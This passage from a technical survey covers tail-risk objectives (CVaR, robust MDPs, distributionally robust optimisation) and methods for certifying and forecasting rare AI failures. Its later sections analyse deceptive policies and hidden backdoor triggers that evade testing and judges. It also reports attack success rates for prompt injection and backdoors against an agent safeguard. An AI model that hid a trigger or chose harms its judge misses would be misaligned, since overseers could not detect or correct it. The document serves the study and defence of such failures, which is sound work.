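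| | Stop at a fault | Attempt the repair |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 10%, computed at the start | 2 | 1.3 |
| CVaR at 10%, computed at the fault | 2 | 4 |
| Average loss over all tasks | 0.2 | 0.13 |

At the start, the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly the tasks with a fault, so the CVaR of planning to repair is the average loss from a repair attempt, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. At the fault, the worst tenth is only the failed repairs, so the CVaR of attempting the repair is 4. An agent that recomputes CVaR with the same α in every state therefore plans to attempt the repair but stops when the fault occurs. This is called time inconsistency, and here it raises the CVaR of the whole task from 1.3 to 2 and the average loss from 0.13 to 0.2.

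One way to keep the agent to its plan is to change α along the way. A fault already puts the task in the worst tenth, so from then on α should be 100 percent. Another way is to use the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. For a fixed threshold t, the agent only has to minimize the average of max(total loss − t, 0), so dynamic programming works again if the state also records the loss so far. The designer then searches for the best t. Recording the loss makes the set of states very large, because the loss can take any value.

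It isn't obvious that a safe agent should keep to its plan. Gagne and Dayan also simulated an agent on a grid with a goal on the right, an exit on the left and lava along the bottom. Moves towards the goal slip downwards twice as often as moves towards the exit. At α = 18 percent, the agent that keeps to its plan heads for the goal from every square, even those beside the lava, where an agent just starting out would head for the exit. The agent that recomputes CVaR sets off for the goal but turns back after slipping. The agent that uses nested CVaR heads for the exit at once. Static CVaR can thus favour risky actions once a task has gone badly, which is when an operator might most want the agent to stop. Adding a separate rule against irreversible actions seems sensible.

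### How nested CVaR compounds

Nested CVaR is time-consistent but can be extremely cautious. It applies a density-ratio cap of 1/α separately at each step, so the cap over T steps is (1/α)^T. With α = 0.1 and ten steps, the cap is ten billion.

If a catastrophe requires ten slips in a row, each with a probability of 10 percent, its probability is one in ten billion. Nested CVaR at the 10 percent level treats the catastrophe as certain, while static CVaR at the same level multiplies its probability by at most ten, to one in a billion.

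In an extended version of the two-step problem, Gagne and Dayan add a chain of unlikely transitions that leads to a loss of 7. If the agent starts the task, it has about a one in 10,000 chance of reaching this loss, and it loses about 0.2 on average. With nested CVaR at α = 0.1, the agent refuses the task and accepts a certain loss of 6 instead.

A designer could keep the overall cap at ten over ten steps by raising α to about 79 percent at each step. But the worst case can then make any single slip at most 26 percent more likely, so the objective gives little extra weight to one rare, disastrous action.

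### Robust Markov decision processes

The same problem arises when the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly. In a robust MDP (Iyengar, 2005; Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005), each pair of state and action has a set of possible transition probabilities. The designer looks for the policy with the lowest expected total loss under the worst probabilities in these sets.

The usual assumption is rectangularity, which means that nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in any other. If U(s, a) is the set for state s and action a, the lowest worst-case loss V from each state satisfies

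V(s) = min over a of { loss(s, a) + max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)·V(s′) }.

The designer can solve a rectangular problem backwards from the end, as with an ordinary MDP, because the worst case for each state and action can be found separately. Without rectangularity, the worst choice in one state may limit which choices are possible in others, so the designer has to consider them together.

Rectangularity is pessimistic when a single cause limits how many things can go wrong together. Suppose an agent must visit ten websites, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a failure, and an attacker can raise this to 10 percent on only one of them. The chance of at least one failure is then about 18 percent. A rectangular set also includes the case where all ten sites have a 10 percent failure rate, which makes the worst-case chance about 65 percent.

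In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) cite Osogami's result that nested coherent risk measures are equivalent to robust MDPs with rectangular uncertainty sets. This explains why nested CVaR is easy to compute but very cautious. They also note that solving robust MDPs without rectangularity is NP-hard in general, although Mannor and co-authors found a tractable case in which the number of changes along any run is limited.

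### One budget for the whole task

Chow and colleagues prove that static CVaR also corresponds to an adversary who changes the transition probabilities, but with one budget for the whole task. The adversary may multiply the probability of each transition, as long as the product of the multipliers along any run is at most 1/α. Because a run's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, the adversary can make any run at most 1/α times as likely, which is the single-step cap applied to whole runs. At α = 10 percent, the adversary can make one transition in a run ten times as likely, or two transitions about 3.2 times as likely each. In the database example, making the fault certain uses the whole budget, so the adversary can't also make the repair more likely to fail.

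Chow and colleagues used this idea to design a dynamic program that adds the current risk level, such as the 100 percent after the fault, to the state. They claimed that it finds the best policy for every α at once, and many later methods built on it. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved that the claim is wrong, no matter how finely the designer divides the risk levels.

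Their counterexample, converted here to losses, has one decision and α = 50 percent. The agent lands in state X or state Y with equal probability. In X, the loss is 90. In Y, the agent can take a safe action with a loss of 100, or a gamble with a 40 percent chance of a loss of 150 and no loss otherwise. The static CVaR is 100 with the safe action and 114 with the gamble, so the best possible value is 100, but the dynamic program returns 96.

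The error comes from the order of the choices. In the real problem, the designer fixes the policy before nature changes the probabilities, but in the program the agent chooses its action afterward. If nature makes state Y certain, the risk level there becomes 100 percent, and the agent in the program gambles for an average loss of 60. Nature therefore does better in the program by giving Y a probability of 60 percent. The two actions then tie at 100, and the total is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96, which no actual policy achieves.

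*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) shows that the dynamic program's value for a policy can understate the policy's CVaR loss but never overstate it. This is the wrong direction for a safety error, because the reported tail risk is lower than the real one. Hau and colleagues confirm that the underlying formula correctly evaluates a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the risk level, and that methods which record the loss so far are unaffected. Whatever the training method, a developer can also run the finished policy many times and compute the CVaR of the total losses directly.

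Godbout and Durand also construct an MDP in which no single policy based on the state and current risk level is best for every starting α. They advise training a policy for one chosen α. Their example doesn't rule out the adjustable language model that Liu and colleagues tuned, which gives single responses and takes α as an input.

### When training never uses the successes

Large agents have too many states for dynamic programming, so developers usually train them with policy gradients. The agent attempts the task many times, and training makes the actions from better attempts more likely. The standard CVaR version uses only the worst fraction α of attempts, or episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) shows that this version can get stuck because it discards every successful episode.

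One test used a maze where reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20 percent of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short route has the best average score, but a longer route around the guard has the better CVaR at 5 percent. Each update drew on 400 episodes and trained on only the worst 20. The agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these were ever among the worst 20, so training never used them.

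In most updates, all the worst episodes had simply run out of time, with the same score of −32. The method weights each episode by the gap between its score and the tail threshold, so equal scores give a gradient of zero. If a share β of episodes has the same worst score, and β is greater than α, the chance of escaping within n updates of N episodes each is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

For β = 25 percent, α = 5 percent and N = 400, the chance is below one in ten million even over a million updates, and larger batches reduce it further.

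This could be a serious problem for language-model agents, because developers often grade agents' tasks as pass or fail. If an agent fails more than 5 percent of its tasks, every episode in the worst 5 percent normally has the same loss, so CVaR training at that level provides no learning signal.

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy combines two changes:

1. Start with α = 100 percent, which is ordinary training, and lower it gradually to the target over the first 80 percent of training.
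2. Sample difficult conditions more often, such as mazes with an expensive guard, and correct for this when computing the gradient.

In the maze, the agent learned the short route when the only change was to lower α gradually. Sampling difficult conditions without changing α did not fix the original problem. The agent learned the long route only when the two methods were combined. In a driving simulation with α = 1 percent, the combination reduced the CVaR cost by 28 percent compared with the baselines, while standard CVaR training produced a worse CVaR than ordinary training.

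These experiments used very small networks, and the method requires some control over the training conditions. A developer who trains a language-model agent in a simulated environment often has this control, and could include more broken tools or misleading web pages. But the method can't oversample a condition that the simulation doesn't include.

### Language-model agents

There is still little published work on training language-model agents with tail objectives. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) notes that such methods are rarely applied to web agents with tools, for which one invalid form or irreversible click can cause failures many steps later. It adds CVaR to a constrained training objective to discourage sequences of actions with a high chance of failure.

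Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, leave the model unchanged and check its actions while it works. Before each action, their safeguard does the following:

1. Sample several possible outputs of the action, and score the cost of each with fixed rules and a language model.
2. Average the highest costs, giving the most weight to the very highest.
3. Compare this figure with what remains of a single budget for the whole task.
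4. Allow the action if it fits the budget. Otherwise reject it and try another, and end the task with a safe reply if the retries also fail.

They tested the safeguard on agents built on four language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions injected into the prompt | 76.9% | 45.2% |
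| Instructions hidden in content the agent reads | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| Planted backdoor | 85.2% | 35.2% |

Performance without an attack barely changed, from 61.8 percent before to 63.6 percent after. The first two rows correspond to relative reductions of 41 and 39 percent, although the figures in the paper's text are 48 and 70 percent. The safeguard helps, but many attacks still succeed.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from using a tail measure. When Pan and colleagues replaced it with a plain average, prompt injections succeeded 78.9 percent of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. But a plain average is lower than a tail average, so the check also became looser if they kept the same budget. A fair comparison would give the average a smaller budget.

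The budget also doesn't control the static CVaR of the whole task, because each check covers only the next action. Suppose the budget is 20, roughly the value Pan and colleagues recommend, and each action has a 1 percent chance of a cost of 30 and otherwise costs nothing. With plain CVaR at 5 percent as the tail measure, each action scores 6 and passes. Over 100 actions, the chance that one of them costs 30 is 63 percent. The safeguard ends the task only after that cost has occurred, and the CVaR of the total cost is 30.

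## Certifying how often a trained model fails badly

After training, an evaluator can treat the model as fixed, whatever objective produced it, and ask how often it fails badly. Because a small test can miss rare failures, the evaluator needs an upper bound on that rate, along with a confidence level and the range of deployments the bound covers.

### Counting failures

The simplest certificate comes from a long run of tests without a failure. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which is 5 percent when np is about 3. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would have failed at least once with more than 95 percent probability, so 3/n is a 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate. Certifying a rate of at most one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

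If some tests fail, the same reasoning gives a higher limit.

| Failures in n tests | 95% upper limit | Tests needed to certify one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

The evaluator has to fix the number of tests, n, before starting. If an evaluator plans three million tests but would extend the run to 4.7 million after seeing one failure, in the hope of seeing no more, a model that fails exactly once in a million inputs has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. A developer who repairs the failure has a new model, which needs three million new tests.

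A large developer can test three million short answers, but three million hour-long agent tasks would take a single agent about 342 years. An operator who receives a billion queries a day and wants less than one failure a day on average would need three billion tests without a failure.

The tests must also be independent draws from the inputs the certificate is meant to cover. Angell and colleagues drew 3.13 million answers from each model, but to only 313 requests. Even if every answer had been harmless and the requests had been a random sample of real ones, an evaluator could conclude only that at most about 1 percent of requests reliably lead to harm.

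Grading errors also weaken the limit. If the judge misses a random fifth of failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

### Allowing for a shift

The limit of 3/n applies to the test distribution P. If no input is more than 100 times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can rise at most a hundredfold, which is the CVaR bound at α = 1 percent. Three million tests without a failure then certify a deployment failure rate of at most one in 10,000, and certifying one in a million takes 300 million such tests. The developer has to justify the factor of 100, just like any other radius.

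Other ambiguity sets can require far more tests. With a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1, keeping the worst-case failure rate at one in a million requires a failure rate of about one in 100 billion under P, which takes about 300 billion tests without a failure to certify.

Evaluators need far fewer tests if they separately test the kinds of input that might become more common. Suppose only the share of questions about medicine doses might change. If the model completes about 37,000 tests on dose questions and another 37,000 on everything else without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is at most one in 10,000 for every mixture of the two groups. That is 74,000 tests instead of three million, but the bound assumes that the mix of prompts within each group stays the same.

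None of these allowances covers inputs missing from P, and the Wasserstein certificate for adversarial training covers only new inputs near the data.

### Limits on quantiles and CVaR

Counting failures doesn't measure how severe they are. When losses are graded, ranking the test results gives an upper limit on VaR, as in conformal prediction. The largest of 59 independent losses is an upper limit on VaR at the 5 percent level with 95 percent confidence, because the probability that all 59 fall below the true VaR is at most 0.95^59, or 4.8 percent.

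Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, extend the use of ranked losses to a whole family of risk measures, and *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies their framework to language models. A basic version has four steps:

1. Run the model on n randomly drawn inputs, grade the responses and sort the losses.
2. Compute a margin ε that covers sampling error at every loss level at once. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov method gives ε = √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) for a confidence of 1 − δ.
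3. Move the worst end of the distribution up by assigning the largest possible loss to an additional fraction ε of responses, taken from those with the lowest losses. This gives an upper limit on every quantile.
4. Average these limits over the worst fraction α to get an upper limit on CVaR.

Suppose a sample of 1,000 responses has the same proportions of losses as system A's record, with 10 losses of 50, 90 of 1 and 900 of 0. At 95 percent confidence, ε is 3.9 percent, so the adjusted distribution has a loss of 50 on 4.9 percent of responses. The upper limit on CVaR at 5 percent is then 48.7, compared with 10.8 for the sample itself.

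The limit is so loose because it uses the same margin at every loss level, even though the share of very bad responses varies much less between samples than the share of mediocre ones. With only three possible grades, the evaluator can get a tighter limit by computing an exact limit on the share of severe failures and assuming that all other responses in the tail have a loss of 1.

| Responses | Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit | Limit from counting severe failures |
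|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
| 10,000 | 22.8 | 12.6 |
| 100,000 | 14.6 | 11.3 |

With many grades, the Berk-Jones method achieves something similar by using a different margin at each rank. Even so, *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) finds that the approach of Snell and colleagues often overestimates the risk. If a developer uses the limit to set, for example, how readily a system withholds an answer, an overestimate makes the system withhold more than it needs to. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) is another attempt to control tail losses in language models.

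*Prompt Risk Control* uses the limits to choose among candidate prompts, such as different standing instructions for a chatbot. Its guarantee holds for all the selected candidates at once, which requires correcting for testing many candidates on the same data. With 20 candidates, for example, dividing δ by 20 raises the limit after a test with no failures from 3/n to about 6/n.

All these upper limits on CVaR assume that the loss can't exceed some maximum M. A model with a loss of M on nearly 3/n of inputs could still produce a sample of n tests without failures, so no valid limit can be lower than about 3M/(αn). With a top grade of 50, α = 5 percent and 1,000 tests without failures, the lowest valid limit is about 3. If the loss has no maximum, no finite limit is valid. If the top grade is set too low, the error may become apparent only after an incident far worse than any response that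 received that grade.

The limits also assume that deployment inputs come from the test distribution. If any input can be up to k times as common in deployment as in testing, the CVaR at α in deployment is at most the CVaR at α/k in testing. With α = 5 percent and k = 100, the evaluator needs the CVaR at 0.05 percent, and the worst 0.05 percent of 1,000 test responses is only half a response.

### Extrapolating from near misses

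A pass/fail test gives the same result for a query that almost caused a failure as for one that came nowhere near it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this discarded information. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows a given harmful behaviour. Their forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query.
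2. Convert it to the score −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is two thirds. Applying it again gives a forecast of 0.2 percent for the worst of 10,000 queries, and applying it once more gives 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000.

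The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms, and the line corresponds to the Gumbel form.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 of them. The next table compares the method with a log-normal curve fitted to all the evaluation queries. The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

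| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Its forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal curve.

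Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out all other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, perhaps because the probabilities were much larger.

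The deployments in these tests were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries but didn't test this. They also assumed that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* identifies two assumptions about the unobserved tail: the line stays straight as far as the deployment size, and the evaluation set includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. The paper tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, with a risk score based on the probability that the response starts with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

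An evaluator may be able to see a bend in the line from the evaluation data, but not that the data are missing a kind of input, because the scores of the other inputs can still lie on a straight line. The error shows only when a larger sample produces scores well above the line. An evaluator can test for this by fitting the line to 1,000 queries and checking it against 100,000 others, but would still miss a kind of input too rare to appear in the larger set.

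### Training a model so that the forecast works

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* also proposes changing the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, the algorithm randomly splits a set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment set. It uses the evaluation set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then updates the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

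A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The main version therefore uses only the parts of the update that would lower a risk score.

In the language-model experiment, Qwen3-0.6B played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32 percent of the prompts were strong attacks, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 (nearly 8 for the typical error). Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecast each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, where an agent crossed a grid with rare traps,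 the factor was 14, about the same as the 15 from simply training the agent to do better.

A gentler version that barely changes the model reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. This figure is probably more relevant to a developer, because the prompts came from real users.

The method needs many examples of the rare failures during training, including the kinds that the later evaluation sets will lack, because it can't straighten the tail for a kind of attack missing from training. Training on a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of risk. For instance, the model might leak the password later in its answer, where the score doesn't measure it. The experimenters checked 8,064 longer answers from a model with 4 billion parameters and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before. A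 developer would need a similar check for any other risk score.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Importance sampling is another way to measure how often a rare failure occurs. It draws samples from a distribution in which the failure is more common, then reweights them to correct for the difference. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They sample answers from an unsafe version of the model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

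For example, suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each of these answers is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original model. Of 500 answers sampled from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is (250/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the evaluator would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing any failure.

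Angell and colleagues create the unsafe version by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To keep this version close to the original, they can blend the two models' predictions or switch back to the original model after the first few words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. However, Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison can't validate estimates far below one in 10,000. The reference values are also noisy. If ten of 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from 0.048 to 0.18 percent. (Angell and colleagues use the same example but print an upper limit of 0.018 percent, which must be a slip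 because it is below the lower one.)

The method assumes that the unsafe version produces every kind of harmful answer that the original does. If the unsafe version almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low without anything in the sample looking wrong. The error might show up if a single answer has an enormous weight, or if estimates from two differently constructed unsafe versions disagree.

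An accurate estimate for one request is also a poor guide to similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to produce a harmful answer. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was zero, but the most harmful rewording had a 14 percent chance of producing one.

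They then used estimates for 30 percent of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. This is much easier than forecasting the worst case in a deployment a thousand times as large. If they split the rewordings at random rather than by original request, nearly every original request in the second group also had a version in the first.

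### Estimates from a network's internals

Importance sampling only works if the evaluator can find inputs that cause the failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives a thought experiment that shows why this requirement might be unnecessary. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code of fixed length, it is practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular code. But an evaluator who knows how the hash works can still estimate the probability of that code by treating the output as random.

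Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (September 2024) proposes using a network's structure in a similar way. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1 percent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40), which is too small to measure by sampling.

The estimate could be wrong because it assumes the features are independent. If a single cause activates all 20 features, the true probability could be as high as 1 percent. Ordinary data may not reveal such a cause, because the features might be unrelated on every input the evaluator has seen. Finding an input that activates many of the features together would expose the mistake.

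Wu and Hilton compared this kind of estimate with importance sampling on language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a given token the model's top prediction, using tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model and computed the reference values from 4.3 billion runs.

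Their main activation-based method splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than both versions of importance sampling. The Alignment Research Center also acknowledged in its 2024 proposal that its methods had not surpassed importance sampling in experiments.

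Parulekar and Liu (2026) qualify this result in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known answers for other tokens, partly because many of the raw estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu point out that an evaluator of a real system wouldn't have those answers. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and methods that use activations did better.

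Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that approaches a rare event in stages. It keeps the sampled activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. A one-in-a-billion event might take nine stages, each of which keeps a tenth of the samples. The new method usually did better than Wu and Hilton's when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Wu and Hilton's method did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate.

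The staged method assumes that a fitted probability curve describes the activations well even in the far tail. Some of its estimates were much too low where the fit was poor. It can also find activations that no text would produce. At a probability of one in a billion, the reference value is based on only about four observed events, so comparing estimates against it is also uncertain. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as empirical estimation, which doesn't certify a model. Neither study tested a network with more than four layers or a failure longer than one token.

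The Alignment Research Center has since reported a clearer success on a simpler problem, estimating the average output of a basic type of network whose parameters are still random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes how to do this without running the network on any input. For wide networks, the estimates were more accurate than sampling. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls this part of the "base case" for an eventual method that would work on any trained network. Trained networks are harder because training creates dependencies between their parts, and these dependencies may be what causes rare failures.

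The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes an algorithm that would estimate a network's average behaviour from an explanation of its structure, which may be too large for a person to understand. In the most general case, the centre aims only to match sampling, not to reach certainty. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, still expects more from methods that examine a model's internals than from those that don't. He gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Passing tests on today's inputs can't rule out such a model, and an estimate from internals could help only if they contain a measurable trace of this behaviour.

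## When an adversary or the model itself chooses the shift

A model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032 in effect picks its own moment to fail. An attacker who sends a chatbot carefully designed prompts also decides when it fails. Most ambiguity sets describe changes that nobody chooses, such as sampling noise or a new mix of users. The argument from a robust objective to safety has three premises and a conclusion:

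1. The deployment distribution lies in the ambiguity set.
2. The loss records the harm, so no output does more harm than its loss indicates.
3. Training found a model whose worst-case expected loss over the set is at most some number B.
4. Therefore the expected harm in deployment is at most B.

The argument is valid because the expected harm under the deployment distribution Q is at most the expected loss under Q, by premise 2, which is at most B, by premises 1 and 3. How far a developer can rely on the premises depends on what causes the shift. The last column below concerns a deceptive policy, a learned system that behaves well when it judges that it is being trained or tested and otherwise pursues another aim.

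| Premise | Accidental change | Attacker | Deceptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment lies in the set | past shifts are some guide | can send inputs outside the set | can wait for an input that no test contains |
| The loss records the harm | the judge errs about as often as in tests | can look for harms the judge misses | can choose harms the judge misses |
| Training found a good model | fresh test data can check this | may find an input that the developer's search missed | has a low measured loss because it behaves well in tests |

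When a shift is accidental, weaknesses in different premises have no particular tendency to coincide. For example, if a judge misses failures at random, the evaluator can correct for the misses. But an attacker who knows which harms the judge misses will cause only those, and then no correction factor is large enough.

### Nature has a budget

DRO tests each model against the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, so the distribution is chosen after the model, as Luo and Mehrotra (2018) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*. An adaptive adversary, who searches for failing inputs and changes tactics after seeing the system respond, therefore gains no advantage from moving second. An adversary limited to the same ambiguity set could do no more harm than the worst distribution, and might do less because it has to search for that distribution.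 It can do more harm only if its budget allows shifts outside the set.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows how a budget of this kind works when a reward model's score is uncertain. An imaginary adversary may change the distribution of the reward r but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original distribution. The worst-case reward is then −β log E[exp(−r/β)], which is entropic risk with the signs reversed. Suppose an answer has a reward of 1 with probability 99 percent and −10 with probability 1 percent, for an average of 0.89. The worst-case reward is 0.80 at β = 10 and −5.4 at β = 1.

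Real attackers don't face this penalty. Typing a rare prompt takes no more effort than typing a common one, and once somebody has published a prompt that works, others can copy it. An attacker can also send the same successful prompt every time, so the expected loss on that attacker's queries is the loss on a single input. This brings back the worst-case problem that DRO was supposed to soften.

The average loss over all users can hide the harm an attacker causes. If an attacker sends 0.1 percent of system A's queries and each causes a loss of 50, the total traffic is a case of Huber contamination, and A's average loss rises only from 0.59 to 0.64. At a million queries a day, the attacker causes 1,000 severe failures. A developer can use rate limits to keep the attacker's share to 0.1 percent, so the bound on the average may be sound. But it is little help with harms that require only one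 success, such as an answer that helps somebody build a weapon.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a startup that tests how well models resist malicious instructions hidden in the content they read. Across 15 attacks, the probability of compromise ranged from 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 percent for an open model from Nvidia. The range suggests that developers can greatly reduce the risk. But if 2.3 percent were the chance of success on each independent attempt, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

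*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warned that worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average ability, since even superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero were highly vulnerable to attack. Gray Swan's figures don't establish whether that gap is closing, because they come from a fixed list of attacks and an attacker may try others.

An attacker's budget may also depend on what the developer decides. Luo and Mehrotra allow the ambiguity set to vary with the decision, as when a shop's price affects demand. Similarly, giving an AI agent access to payments might make it a more attractive target. Suppose access lowers the average loss in ordinary use from 0.59 to 0.4, but raises the largest plausible share of attacks from 0.1 to 1 percent. If each attack causes a loss of 50, the worst-case average loss is 0.90 with access and 0.64 without.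 A developer who assumed 0.1 percent in both cases would compute 0.45 with access and wrongly grant it. Luo and Mehrotra's main results assume a fixed, finite list of scenarios, so their method can account for more frequent attacks but not for attacks that nobody has listed.

### A hidden trigger

Suppose a model behaves well except when its input contains a trigger phrase that has a probability of one in a billion under the reference distribution. The table shows how large a shift from that distribution is needed to make the trigger more common.

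| Share of inputs with the trigger | Density ratio | KL radius | Chi-squared radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 1,000 | 0.000006 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 10 million | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100% | 1 billion | 20.7 | 1 billion |

The KL radius in the last row is the logarithm of the density ratio. The tail fraction would have to be one in a billion for CVaR to put all its weight on the trigger.

A KL radius of only 0.15 allows the trigger phrase to appear in 1 percent of inputs, but the computed worst case can reflect this only if someone has measured the loss on inputs containing the phrase. A sample of ten million examples from the reference distribution has about a 1 percent chance of containing the phrase even once. If the sample doesn't contain it, no KL, chi-squared or CVaR objective computed on that sample can account for it.

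A Wasserstein ball can include inputs that are missing from the sample. If the trigger is a distance d from ordinary inputs, distributions in a ball of radius r can place up to r/d of their probability on inputs with the trigger. With a radius of 0.1 word edits per prompt, a five-word trigger can appear in up to 2 percent of prompts. The ∞-Wasserstein ball instead limits the edits to each prompt, so a limit of four words excludes the trigger and a limit of five allows it in every prompt.

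The ball contains the trigger in principle, but training still has to find it. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 3 × 10^23 five-word phrases. If the loss stays flat until all five words are present, the gradient doesn't indicate where to search. Premise 1 then holds but premise 3 fails, and the developer gets no warning because the search returns a low worst-case loss. A trigger with partial effects would be much easier to find, for example if three of the five words were enough to make the model behave oddly.

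### Inputs that nobody can produce yet

Some triggers cannot be found by any search. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can recognise the trigger because checking a proposed factorisation is easy, but a tester could produce the trigger only by factoring the number. Somebody may well publish the factors while the model is in use.

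Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) discusses this example and more ordinary ones, such as a model trained on web text that could use the date to distinguish training from deployment. Hubinger argues that including good behaviour in the training loss guarantees it only on average, and only if the distribution doesn't shift. DRO extends that guarantee to the shifts in the ambiguity set, but no set that a developer can search includes the factors of a number nobody has factored.

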